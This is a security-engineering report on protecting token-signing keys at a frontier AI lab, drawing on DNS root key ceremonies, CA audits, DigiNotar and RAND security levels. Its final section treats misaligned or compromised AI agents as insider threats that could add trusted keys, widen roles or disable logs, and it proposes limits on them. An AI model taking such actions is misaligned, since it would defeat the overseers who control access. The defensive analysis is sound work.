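Microsoft's certificate status server, the Online Responder, originally reported any certificate that was not on the revocation list as good. Microsoft's *The Online Responder service does not return a deterministic GOOD* describes an update that lets the server read the serial numbers the authority has issued and answer "unknown" for any others. Someone has to refresh the list of issued serial numbers regularly, because a new certificate counts as unknown until its number is added. Public authorities must not answer "good" for unknown certificates. A discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker traces this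 rule to the 2011 break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar.

A participant in the mailing-list thread *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* pointed out that a forger can defeat this check by copying the serial number of a genuine certificate. Comparing a hash of the whole certificate is much better. Domain controllers include such a hash, called the thumbprint, when they log a certificate login through Kerberos. The lab can look up each thumbprint in a copy of the authority's database and investigate any that are missing.

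Staff certificates should cause few false alarms. If 5,000 employees renew their certificates every 90 days, the authority issues about 56 a day, so it can easily save each record before releasing the certificate. Programs with hourly certificates need at least 4.8 million a day, so lost records become a problem again.

Some Windows logins use a component called Schannel instead of Kerberos, and their logon events do not identify the certificate. The lab should restrict these logins or review them separately. OpenSSH records the certificate's serial number, its label and the authority that signed it, so the lab can compare SSH logins too. However, a forger who copies the number and label from a genuine certificate would pass the comparison.

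## What public certificate authorities do with their root keys

Public certificate authorities sign the certificates that let browsers recognize websites. A thief who stole a public authority's key could impersonate almost any website, whereas a stolen corporate authority key exposes one company. Public authorities therefore create and use their root keys in scripted, witnessed and recorded procedures called key ceremonies.

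The best-documented ceremonies protect a different kind of root key, the one for the internet's domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect false answers. Verisign maintains the list of top-level domains such as .com and signs it with an online key. An offline root key signs only the short list of keys that resolvers should accept. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate that performs the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

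### A root key ceremony in order

Staff first write a script for the ceremony. In *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, IANA invites the public to read the draft in advance and watch the live broadcast, and a few observers can attend in person. Ondřej Filip, who holds credentials for the root key, lists a 2022 ceremony with 14 people that lasted six hours and a 2023 ceremony with 19 people that lasted three and a half hours.

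The ceremonies alternate between Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. At each site, the ceremony room contains a locked cage with two safes. One safe holds the HSMs, and the other holds deposit boxes with the credentials that activate them. No authorized person may be alone in the room or the cage. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people to generate or use a key:

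| Role | Number | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | The running of the script, and a guard key for the deposit boxes |
| Internal witness | 2 | Access to the room, jointly with the administrator |
| Safe controller | 2 | The combination of one safe each |
| Crypto officer | 3 of the site's 7 | The key to one deposit box each |
| System administrator | 1 | Repairs to equipment |

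Crypto officers are volunteers who are not allowed to work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. A deposit box opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's guard key.

Before accepting a new HSM, staff compare its serial number and the number on its tamper-evident bag with those the manufacturer sent separately. The computer that controls the HSM runs an operating system that IANA publishes, so outsiders can examine it. To create a root key, the participants then take these steps:

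1. Three officers insert their credentials into the HSM, one at a time. They must stay for as long as it is active.
2. The HSM generates the key, and the administrator announces a hash of the public key to the witnesses.
3. The HSM exports encrypted backups, two for each site.
4. Staff copy the key to the other HSMs in the room and lock the local backups in the safe.
5. Couriers carry the remaining backups to the other site in sealed bags. If they lose track of one, ICANN's affiliate must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

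IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN on every officer's smart card to 11223344. Since the policy is public, the PIN protects nothing, and security depends on the bags, boxes and safes and on the need to bring three outsiders into the room.

Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can restore it. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides a secret $S$ in a random polynomial,

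$$f(x) = S + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 \bmod P,$$

where $P$ is a prime, and gives holder number $i$ the value $f(i)$. Five values determine the polynomial and therefore $S$, while four reveal nothing about it.

A higher quorum makes collusion harder but also makes it more likely that too few holders will be available. If each of seven holders has a 10% chance of being unavailable, independently, a quorum of five fails 2.6% of the time and a quorum of three about 0.02%. The lower quorum therefore makes sense for routine signing and the higher one for rare recoveries.

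Holders can also become unavailable at the same time. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who signed nine months of key lists, instead of the usual three months, in one ceremony. That kept DNSSEC working, but for a time the staff held credentials that outsiders were supposed to control.

A normal signing ceremony takes place each quarter. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file of the public keys it will use, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). A Verisign representative may read out the file's hash over a loudspeaker phone so that participants can check they have the right file. The HSM then signs nine lists, one for each ten-day period in the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap.

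Afterwards, staff seal the equipment in numbered bags and return it to the safes. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* records the session that created the current key in April 2024. It includes the annotated script, recordings from three cameras and the computer's logs.

### The Baseline Requirements and WebTrust audits

Certificate authorities that issue public website certificates follow the Baseline Requirements, written by the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers. An authority must keep its private keys in hardware validated to at least FIPS 140 level 3, or to a comparable standard under the Common Criteria. The DNS root policy calls for level 4 under the older version of FIPS 140, or level 3 under the newer one.

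An authority must follow a script to create a root key, and more than one trusted person must take part. A qualified auditor must either witness the process or receive a video of it, then report on whether the authority followed the script. Backing up or restoring a key requires at least two people. The Forum's network rules require authorities to keep root systems offline, and an authorized person must deliberately issue a command for each root signature.

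The rules do not set a quorum such as three of seven, so authorities choose their own. The nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, the largest public authority, requires at least two people in trusted roles to generate keys or enter the areas that hold its systems. VeriSign's old certificate business, which Symantec bought in 2010, required three shares to sign an authority's certificate. Neither depends on outside volunteers the way the DNS root does.

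Public certificate authorities must be audited for every year of operation, usually under WebTrust, a program run by Canada's accounting profession. A WebTrust auditor compares the authority's published practice statement with what its staff did. The auditor examines records of key ceremonies and of access to secure rooms, checks a sample of certificates, and gives an opinion on whether the controls worked during the period. The audit can reveal a missing log or a ceremony with too few people. But the auditor sees only a sample and does not try to break in, so a clean report is limited evidence about what a skilled intruder could do.

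### DigiNotar and the browsers' penalties

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, had passed its audits before an intruder entered its network in June 2011. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July but did not warn the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August, when a user's Chrome browser in Iran rejected it because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to sign for Google.

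DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs that required smart cards to activate, and its servers in a physically secure room. The security company Fox-IT found that the servers all belonged to one Windows domain, which the intruder could reach over the network and control with a single weak administrator password. At least some of the keys were already active, so the intruder could have the HSMs sign whatever data they submitted. DigiNotar could not supply records of when its staff had used most of the cards.

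The case predates the Baseline Requirements, which took effect in 2012. The Forum later added network rules that require a yearly penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in.

The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists within days, and it was bankrupt by 20 September. They have since acted against much larger authorities:

- In 2016 Mozilla and others rejected new certificates from WoSign, a Chinese authority that had backdated certificates to avoid a ban on a weak hash function. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from the Hong Kong office of WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young.
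- In 2017 Google decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates after repeated failures to follow the rules. So many websites used them that the process lasted until October 2018.
- In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, citing a pattern of compliance failures. There was no sign that anyone had stolen an Entrust key.

These decisions give authorities a strong commercial reason to follow the rules even when no attack has occurred. The penalty comes more slowly for a large authority, because removing it at once would break many websites. An identity provider with thousands of customers would be similarly hard to abandon.

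### Public logs of certificates

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed because website owners could not see which certificates an unfamiliar authority had issued for their sites. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the attack, requires certificates to appear in public logs. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome has required these promises for all new public certificates since April 2018.

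A log operator could try to remove an entry later or show different people different logs. To make this detectable, the log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, until a single hash remains:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The operator signs the final hash. Changing any entry changes that hash, so observers who compare copies can catch an operator who rewrites the log. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion, the operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes.

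These logs help only if someone reads them and recognizes certificates that should not be there. In September 2015 Google used them to find a certificate for google.com that a Symantec authority had issued without Google's request. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. They were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025.

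A lab would not want to publish its employees' logins or the names of its internal systems. It could instead keep a private log of changes to its trusted keys and have applications reject any key missing from it. With a few hundred entries a year, two teams could check every one. That would help against intruders like those of 2020, who added their own keys to victims' cloud settings.

### The root key change of October 2026

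The DNS root key is a good test of replacing a widely cached key because millions of resolvers hold a copy of the public key and ICANN controls few of them. The root key's operators had replaced it only once before, in October 2018, after the postponement mentioned earlier. Most resolver operators were well prepared, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018).

For the second change, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new public key entered the DNS on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first planned use. Many resolvers automatically accept a new root key after seeing it for 30 days under a valid signature from the old key. The 30-day wait protects against someone who briefly gains use of the old key, because it gives the operators time to notice and remove any false key. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (May 2026) still left open whether all the resolvers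 had learned the new key and how anyone could measure this.

At an August ceremony, the operators signed separate sets of key lists for making the switch, delaying it and reversing it, according to the logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*. If the switch had failed, they could therefore have returned to the old key without calling the officers back.

The switch took place on 11 October at 14:00 UTC. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced four days later that the switch had gone as planned, but that some systems had reportedly been affected and it was assessing them. Resolvers may cache the root's key list for two days, so four days was long enough for most failures to appear. JPRS doesn't say how many systems were affected.

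The operators can reverse the change until they revoke the old key, which they plan to do on 11 January 2027. The old key has to sign its own revocation, so they cannot destroy it before then. ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) schedules the key's destruction for the second and third quarters of 2027, one site at a time.

This is good evidence that a planned change can work across equipment the key's owner does not control, but much weaker evidence that a change would work after a theft, when a lab cannot wait 21 months or go back to the old key. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* covers a suspected loss or compromise, but the operators have never had to use it on a live root key. Publishing a standby key early would help, because resolvers that already trust it could switch without the 30-day wait. IANA now plans to publish each new key about two years before use and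 replace keys roughly every three years.

The operators also had to abandon a key they generated in 2023. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that the HSMs protecting it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support. A lab planning to keep an offline key for years should check how long the manufacturer will support the hardware and how the key could be moved to replacement hardware.

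### An offline key that authorizes online keys

The DNS root key signs nine key lists in an ordinary quarter, or 36 a year. The hypothetical lab signs about 5.3 billion tokens a year, but it can still divide the signing work the way DNS does between its two keys. An offline key would sign only lists of approved token-signing keys.

Before each quarterly ceremony, the online HSMs would generate their keys and export the public halves. Officers would check the hashes of those public keys and use the offline key to sign 90 daily lists. Each list would carry a number, an expiry time 48 hours after its start, and the applications and tenants each key may sign for. An application would then make four checks:

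1. The signature on the list matches the offline public key installed when staff set up the application.
2. The list has started and has not expired.
3. Its number is no lower than that of the latest list the application has accepted.
4. The token's signature matches a key on the list, and that key may sign for this application and tenant.

An intruder who takes over the web server that publishes the lists can no longer add a key, because applications would reject the altered list. The offline key also makes it safer to replace online keys often, since applications do not need a new trusted root each time.

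It does not stop an intruder from misusing an approved key as a signing oracle, so the lab still needs the signing service described earlier.

The lab must be able to respond to a stolen token key without assembling the officers. The DNS root policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is far too slow for such a theft. At the quarterly ceremony, the lab could sign a second series of 90 lists that contain only standby keys, and number them higher than the ordinary series. After a theft, it would publish the emergency list for that day, and every application that received it would then reject all the lower-numbered ordinary lists. An HSM would take less than a second to make the 180 signatures for both series.

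If the thief blocked an application's downloads, the stolen key would work there until the last ordinary list expired, at most 48 hours later. This limit holds only if the thief has no copies of the lists for later days, so the lab should store the unpublished lists away from the signing servers and release one a day.

Losing the offline key would be much worse, because staff would have to install a new trusted key in every application. The lab should create a successor well in advance and install its public key alongside the current one, as the DNS operators did. Separate officers should hold the successor's private key.

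### Signed key sets and OpenID Federation

An ordinary OpenID Connect key set is unsigned. OpenID Federation, an extension for organizations that do not all know one another, adds signed statements. An application starts with the public key of a trust anchor, an organization it already trusts. The trust anchor signs a statement naming the identity provider's federation key, sometimes through an intermediate organization. The provider then uses its federation key to sign its list of token-signing keys. The application checks each signature and expiry date. The lab's offline key could be either the trust anchor's key or the federation key.

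Italy's national digital identity system uses OpenID Federation, but at the end of 2025 the major cloud platforms still relied on ordinary key sets for customers' logins, as did most commercial applications. SAML's older equivalent is signed metadata, which research and education networks have used for years. Their usual software, Shibboleth, can reject metadata that has expired or has a bad signature. Many commercial SAML applications use pinned certificates instead.

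The lab could use signed lists first in the application that manages its model weights, because the lab can write that application's checks itself. For other applications, a small internal server could verify the signed list and publish an ordinary key set. This would protect the lab from a false list upstream, but an intruder on the internal server could still supply one. The server would help little with a cloud console if the cloud company insists on downloading keys directly from the identity provider.

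Ceremonies also take work to set up. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* reports that many operators of top-level domains hold ceremonies like those for the DNS root but lack a common approach, especially to tools. A lab that writes its own tools should have outsiders review them, since a mistake in the tools could affect every key the lab approves.

### Procedure without an outside enforcer

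A ceremony proves only that people followed a procedure. If the authority had used the faulty Infineon library described earlier, a correct ceremony could still have produced a key that outsiders could compute, even with every witness watching. The cameras record who touched the HSM, but not what its firmware did. The lab can reduce this risk by testing the public key for known weaknesses and publishing the software it uses internally for review, but it still has to trust the HSM's manufacturer.

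Nobody has reported a theft of the DNS root key since signing began in July 2010. This is encouraging but weak evidence that key ceremonies prevent theft, because nobody knows how many attackers have tried. The key is also less convenient for a thief than one that gives access to mailboxes from anywhere, because using it requires intercepting or redirecting a victim's DNS traffic.

BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* argues that a ceremony's form matters less than its accountability, and that an automated change can be governed just as well if it has equivalent separation of powers, evidence and conditions for stopping. This is the right approach for a company, because a lab gains little from safes and numbered bags if one administrator can add a trusted key through a settings page.

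The lack of an outside enforcer is harder to fix. Chrome's developers could punish Entrust because they controlled which authorities the browser trusted. Nobody has that power over a company's internal keys, and even the Cyber Safety Review Board could only make recommendations to Microsoft. The lab can hire an auditor to report failures, but its managers can ignore the reports.

A lab can create a limited substitute by letting the team that runs the weights application keep its own list of trusted keys and refuse new ones. If the identity team could not produce the ceremony's recording, logs and signed hashes, the new key would not work for model weights. Senior managers could still overrule the refusal, but they would have to do so openly, and the lab could require them to report it to the board.

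## A custody standard for a frontier AI lab

How well a lab should guard its signing keys depends on who is likely to attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a widely used scale of five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. RAND, a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts for the study and offers the measures for each level as a rough guide, not a compliance standard.

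| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect logins and keys | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on and multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Hardware security keys for sensitive work | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several approvers for each copy of the weights, and at most 20 people able to make one | 2 |
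| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and logs that nobody can edit | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | 8 |

RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights. One is to take over a system that issues credentials, as attackers did when they forged Microsoft cloud tokens in 2020. But RAND doesn't mention token-signing keys in its overview of the measures at each security level. The closest rule, at security level 3 (SL3), is that a device holding information critical to the weights' security, such as an encryption key, should not also run less secure applications. A lab could reasonably apply that rule to its signing key.

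Some of the other measures work only while the signing key is safe. RAND recommends single sign-on because fewer ways of logging in give attackers fewer targets. This is sound advice, but it makes every application depend on one issuer. At SL2, employees must authenticate with a hardware key for every sensitive action or at short intervals, such as every 60 seconds. If an application's only evidence of that check is a token, an attacker with the signing key can forge a token showing that the check took place.

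### The Security Level 5 draft

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, released the first draft of a standard for Security Level 5, the highest level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend. The task force's participants include decision-makers from AI labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

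The draft covers only measures that labs must plan years ahead, so it leaves out much of ordinary identity security. Its section on identification and authentication has one control, which requires AI accelerators (the chips that train and run models) to prove their identity with hardware-protected keys. Another section calls for two people to authorize sensitive operations, especially those involving the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. The draft does not specify whether these keys include token-signing keys.

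A lab may enforce this rule by splitting a secret between two people or by using an approval workflow. If the workflow relies on the identity provider, a thief with the provider's signing key can impersonate both approvers. The key does not let the thief forge half of a split secret that an employee keeps on a separate device.

The draft also isolates the protected network from the outside world, so a hosted identity provider could not serve it. The lab would have to run its own login servers and defend them better than many victims did in 2020. Isolation is also imperfect. One expert told RAND that classified networks that test for leaks record about 300 unintended communications a year.

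RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. The Task Force wants labs to have the ability, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to do so. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach that level.

### What the labs have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published security commitments, mostly in general terms. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025, is meant mainly to stop non-state attackers. The company said its measures included limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to weights. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended RAND security levels for different capabilities, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

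OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for restricted access and multifactor login. The company had given more detail in June 2024, describing an identity system built on Microsoft's Entra ID and saying that access to model weights required several approvals. Under that design, the security of OpenAI's logins depended partly on how well Microsoft protected its signing keys.

None of the three companies explained in these documents how it or its provider protects token-signing keys. This is only weak evidence of neglect, since a lab has good reason to keep such details private. Labs also revise their policies often, so current practice may be stricter or looser than these documents suggest.

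The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they are not yet ready to withstand a determined state intelligence service. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model using access given to a contractor. Better custody of signing keys would probably not have prevented this, because the contractor's access was genuine.

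Broader AI security guidance has the same gap. For the design phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends multifactor login, role-based access, and secret managers for API keys (the credentials programs use to call a service). It has no control for token-signing keys.

### Whether a federal high-impact rating is enough

FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services. Its High baseline is for unclassified systems where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm, as the theft of a frontier model could.

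The rating is practical because outside assessors check the service, large providers already offer rated services, and a customer can require the rating in a contract. For high-impact systems, the final NIST guidance also requires isolated signing and a new key at least every 90 days. This is a good starting point for defending against criminal groups.

FedRAMP High is not enough against state intelligence services. It is an impact rating, which measures how much harm a breach would do, whereas RAND's security levels measure how capable an attacker a system can withstand. RAND lists FedRAMP High as one of dozens of items at SL4, along with four independent layers of defense. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build SL5 on Impact Level 6, a Defense Department standard that includes FedRAMP High and adds to it.

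FedRAMP also approves the provider's service, not the lab's use of it, so a lab could use a High-rated identity provider and still let one administrator add a trusted key through a settings page. The federal guidance does not require a second proof before a token opens the most valuable files. Galluzzo and Regenscheid leave that to each organization.

### Requirements for two kinds of attacker

The standard below for the hypothetical lab has two sets of requirements. The first corresponds roughly to SL3 and the second to SL4, and a lab facing state services needs both. An asterisk marks a requirement inferred from the attacks and incidents described so far. All other requirements come from a published source.

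| Area | Capable criminal groups | State services, in addition | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The signing key stays in an HSM. An auditor matches the HSM's attestation to the published public key.* | The key for the weights application has its own HSMs from a second manufacturer,* in a room nobody may enter alone. | A copied key works anywhere and leaves no record at the lab. | About $13,000 a year per rented HSM; later, a guarded room and a second product to maintain |
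| Signing authorization | The signing service writes each token itself and refuses any request without evidence of a login.* | Each token for the weights application needs a new touch of a security key. Two people approve changes to the service, after a 24-hour wait.* | An HSM signs for whoever controls its server. | Custom software; urgent fixes take a day |
| Scope | Each key works only for its own segment. Every application refuses the wrong keys in a test.* | The weights application accepts only keys on a list signed by an offline key.* | One stolen or added key should not open everything. | Tests after every change; a ceremony each quarter |
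| Usage period | The lab replaces the key at least every 90 days. | Relying parties trust a key for 90 days in total, including its time on standby.* | Nobody may notice a theft. | Four rotations a year, or about eight, each of which could cause an outage |
| Detection | An alarm sounds within 15 minutes if a system leading to the weights accepts a token with no issuance record.* | The weights application refuses such a token.* Nobody can edit the logs. | A forged token has a valid signature. | About one false alarm a day; a database failure stops work on the weights |
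| Emergency rotation | In a yearly drill, every application refuses the withdrawn key within an hour.* | Systems leading to the weights refuse it within five minutes and end the sessions it opened.* | A thief could copy a terabyte in about two hours. | Genuine tokens fail too; two people are always on call |
| Outside assurance | Expert testers receive the design, the code and an employee's account. | In a copy of the system, testers receive a valid token for any user they name and still cannot get the weights.* | A clean audit does not show that an attack would fail. | Specialists' fees; outsiders learn the design |

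The rules on HSMs and key scope come from the December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, which was stricter about hardware than the final version. The 90-day limit comes from the final guidance. The rule that nobody enters the room alone follows the SL5 draft. The uneditable logs and the testers' access to the design and code come from RAND, which suggests sending the logs through a one-way connection to a separate network.

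RAND also recommends the 24-hour wait, but for changes to the code that handles the weights. The wait is meant to stop an attacker with two employees' laptops from proposing and approving a change overnight. Extending it to the signing service makes sense, because a change there could let the same attacker impersonate anyone. The lab would need a faster procedure for fixing a flaw that attackers were already using, with more approvers instead of the wait.

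A lab that cannot do everything at once should start with the wrong-key tests and the emergency drill. Neither needs new hardware, and they find weaknesses that buying an HSM would not fix, such as an application that accepts any key on a list.

The emergency account for repairing the identity provider is the hardest part to get right. RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" access, meaning special access for emergencies or legal compliance, because it bypasses many defenses at once. At SL5, RAND rules out alternative ways to recover keys. The lab can limit the danger by letting the emergency account restore logins but not decrypt weights. With that restriction, if the identity provider and the weight-decryption service fail on the same night, researchers will have to wait for both to be restored.

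### What the lab controls and what it must buy

A lab that rents its identity provider cannot carry out much of this standard itself, so it must require the contract terms suggested earlier on who can use the key, immediate rotation and notice of a theft. The lab also needs a signing key that serves no other customer, evidence that the key is in an HSM, and issuance records that arrive within minutes and identify each token.

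The lab needs its cloud provider to supply complete records of who read the storage bucket, a way to revoke temporary credentials immediately, and notice before the provider changes how it checks tokens. A change of that kind, which no customer could have seen, made Microsoft's mail system vulnerable in 2022.

The lab controls the rest directly: which issuers and keys its own applications accept, what each role may do, who can change the settings, and where the decryption keys for the weights are stored. It can also limit outgoing traffic and keep its own copy of the logs.

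KPMG, a consultancy, suggests that organizations consider clarifying responsibilities with cloud providers as one early step. RAND goes further at SL3 and requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself. That includes an identity provider that can sign a token for any employee.

A provider may refuse some of these terms because a shared signing key is part of how its service works, and changing that for one customer could be expensive. A frontier lab has more bargaining power than most customers, but contractual damages paid after a theft would not recover the weights. If the provider will not supply a separate key or share records promptly, the lab should assume that someone will eventually forge a token and should require more than a token for access to the weights.

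### Whether one token should ever release the weights

Under a strict standard, no single token, however well signed, should be enough to release model weights. The lab would also require a second approval based on evidence from different keys, administrators and equipment. The access service and separately registered security keys described earlier would meet this requirement.

The best argument for a custody standard comes from RAND's definition of independent layers of defense. RAND recommends such layers at SL3 and above, and each should remain secure even if all the others fail completely. Suppose a lab protects its weights with an access rule, an approval workflow and a restricted network, and staff reach the controls of all three with tokens from the same identity provider. Anyone who can forge those tokens can get past all three, so they count as a single layer under RAND's definition.

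The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also offers a precedent. It requires connections between buildings to use two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The draft applies this rule only to network equipment, so extending it to logins is an inference, but the reasoning is the same.

One objection to a second login system is that it gives attackers another target. RAND lists neglected alternative logins among the ways attackers get in, and warns that organizations with modest security budgets often add more flaws than they remove when they build their own tools. At SL3 and above, RAND considers some custom work worthwhile, provided the work builds on established products. The objection is therefore strong for a start-up and fairly weak for a company that spends billions on training. A second system also makes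 the lab less secure if either system alone can release the weights.

A better objection is that a limit on outgoing data would protect the weights more simply. RAND suggests a yearly cap on the data leaving the protected systems, for example 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, so a full copy would take 20 years. A thief could manage with less, because models often work well with their numbers rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be dangerous enough. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. Stealing 100 gigabytes would still take two years.

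This cap is excellent protection, and a lab facing state services should have it, but the second approval is still necessary. Labs sometimes have to move a complete copy to a new data center, which requires an exception to the cap, and a forger would try to authorize that exception. The experts RAND consulted also disagreed sharply about whether such caps work without hurting legitimate research. A cap that stops a terabyte also doesn't protect small secrets, because a 2048-bit signing key would pass through this one in under a fifth of a second.

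Waiting for approvals slows research. If the twenty people who use the weights application make 25 requests a day between them and wait 20 minutes for each approval, they lose more than eight hours a day in total. Some will ask for broader access than they need to avoid asking again, and approvers who see the same harmless request every day may stop reading it.

Outages could cost much more. If a training job on 100,000 accelerators stops overnight and waits an hour for an approver, the lab wastes $200,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour. The lab can avoid this by having people approve the whole job in advance, including its code and the machines it may use. After a restart, the access service checks that neither has changed and releases the decryption key without another approval. An attacker who finds a flaw in the approved code can also exploit it without a new approval, so that code needs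 careful review.

A second approval would also leave much of the lab's valuable knowledge exposed. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These insights are spread across code, documents and messages, and the lab cannot require two approvals every time someone opens a file. Their security still depends mostly on protecting the ordinary signing key.

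On balance, the strict position is right for copying, exporting or decrypting weights, and for changing who may do so. RAND's requirement for two independent layers means a lab should have this second approval even at SL3. At the higher level, the lab should also require it any time a person reads the weights directly. It should not apply to questions that customers or employees put to a running model, because the answers do not contain the weights and the delay would make the product useless.

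### AI agents with tokens

There is still little published guidance on agents. KPMG reported that advice tailored to agents would follow the NIST draft. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defenses to a later version. They describe a useful arrangement in which models write and run research experiments in confined environments with few privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

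Some further rules follow from the attacks already described, though no source here has tested them on agents.

An agent should have its own identity rather than borrow the token of the engineer who started it. Its token can name both the agent and the engineer, so that the logs show who asked for the work and which program did it. The lab can then stop one agent without locking out the engineer, and give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer has. The agent's tokens should expire when the task ends.

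An agent should not count as one of the two approvers. Two agents running the same model may well be misled by the same request, so together they offer little more protection than one. Agents can still help people decide, for instance by pointing out that a request covers more data than similar earlier ones.

Agents that administer the identity system need the tightest limits, because they could add a trusted key, widen a role or turn off a log without stealing anything first. The lab can let an agent prepare these changes, but two people should confirm them with hardware keys on a screen that the agent does not control. An agent can reasonably end a suspicious session by itself, since a mistake would lock out one user for a few minutes. It should not be able to withdraw a signing key by itself, because a mistake could stop every login at the lab. Microsoft's automation caused a similar outage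 in 2021.

People cannot approve everything that agents do. If 2,000 agents each made one request a day that touched the weights, and each request took two minutes to review, approvers would spend about 67 hours a day on reviews. The lab should instead keep nearly all agents away from the weights and let them use the model through an interface that returns only answers. For the few jobs that need more access, people can approve each job once, along with its code, machines and end date.
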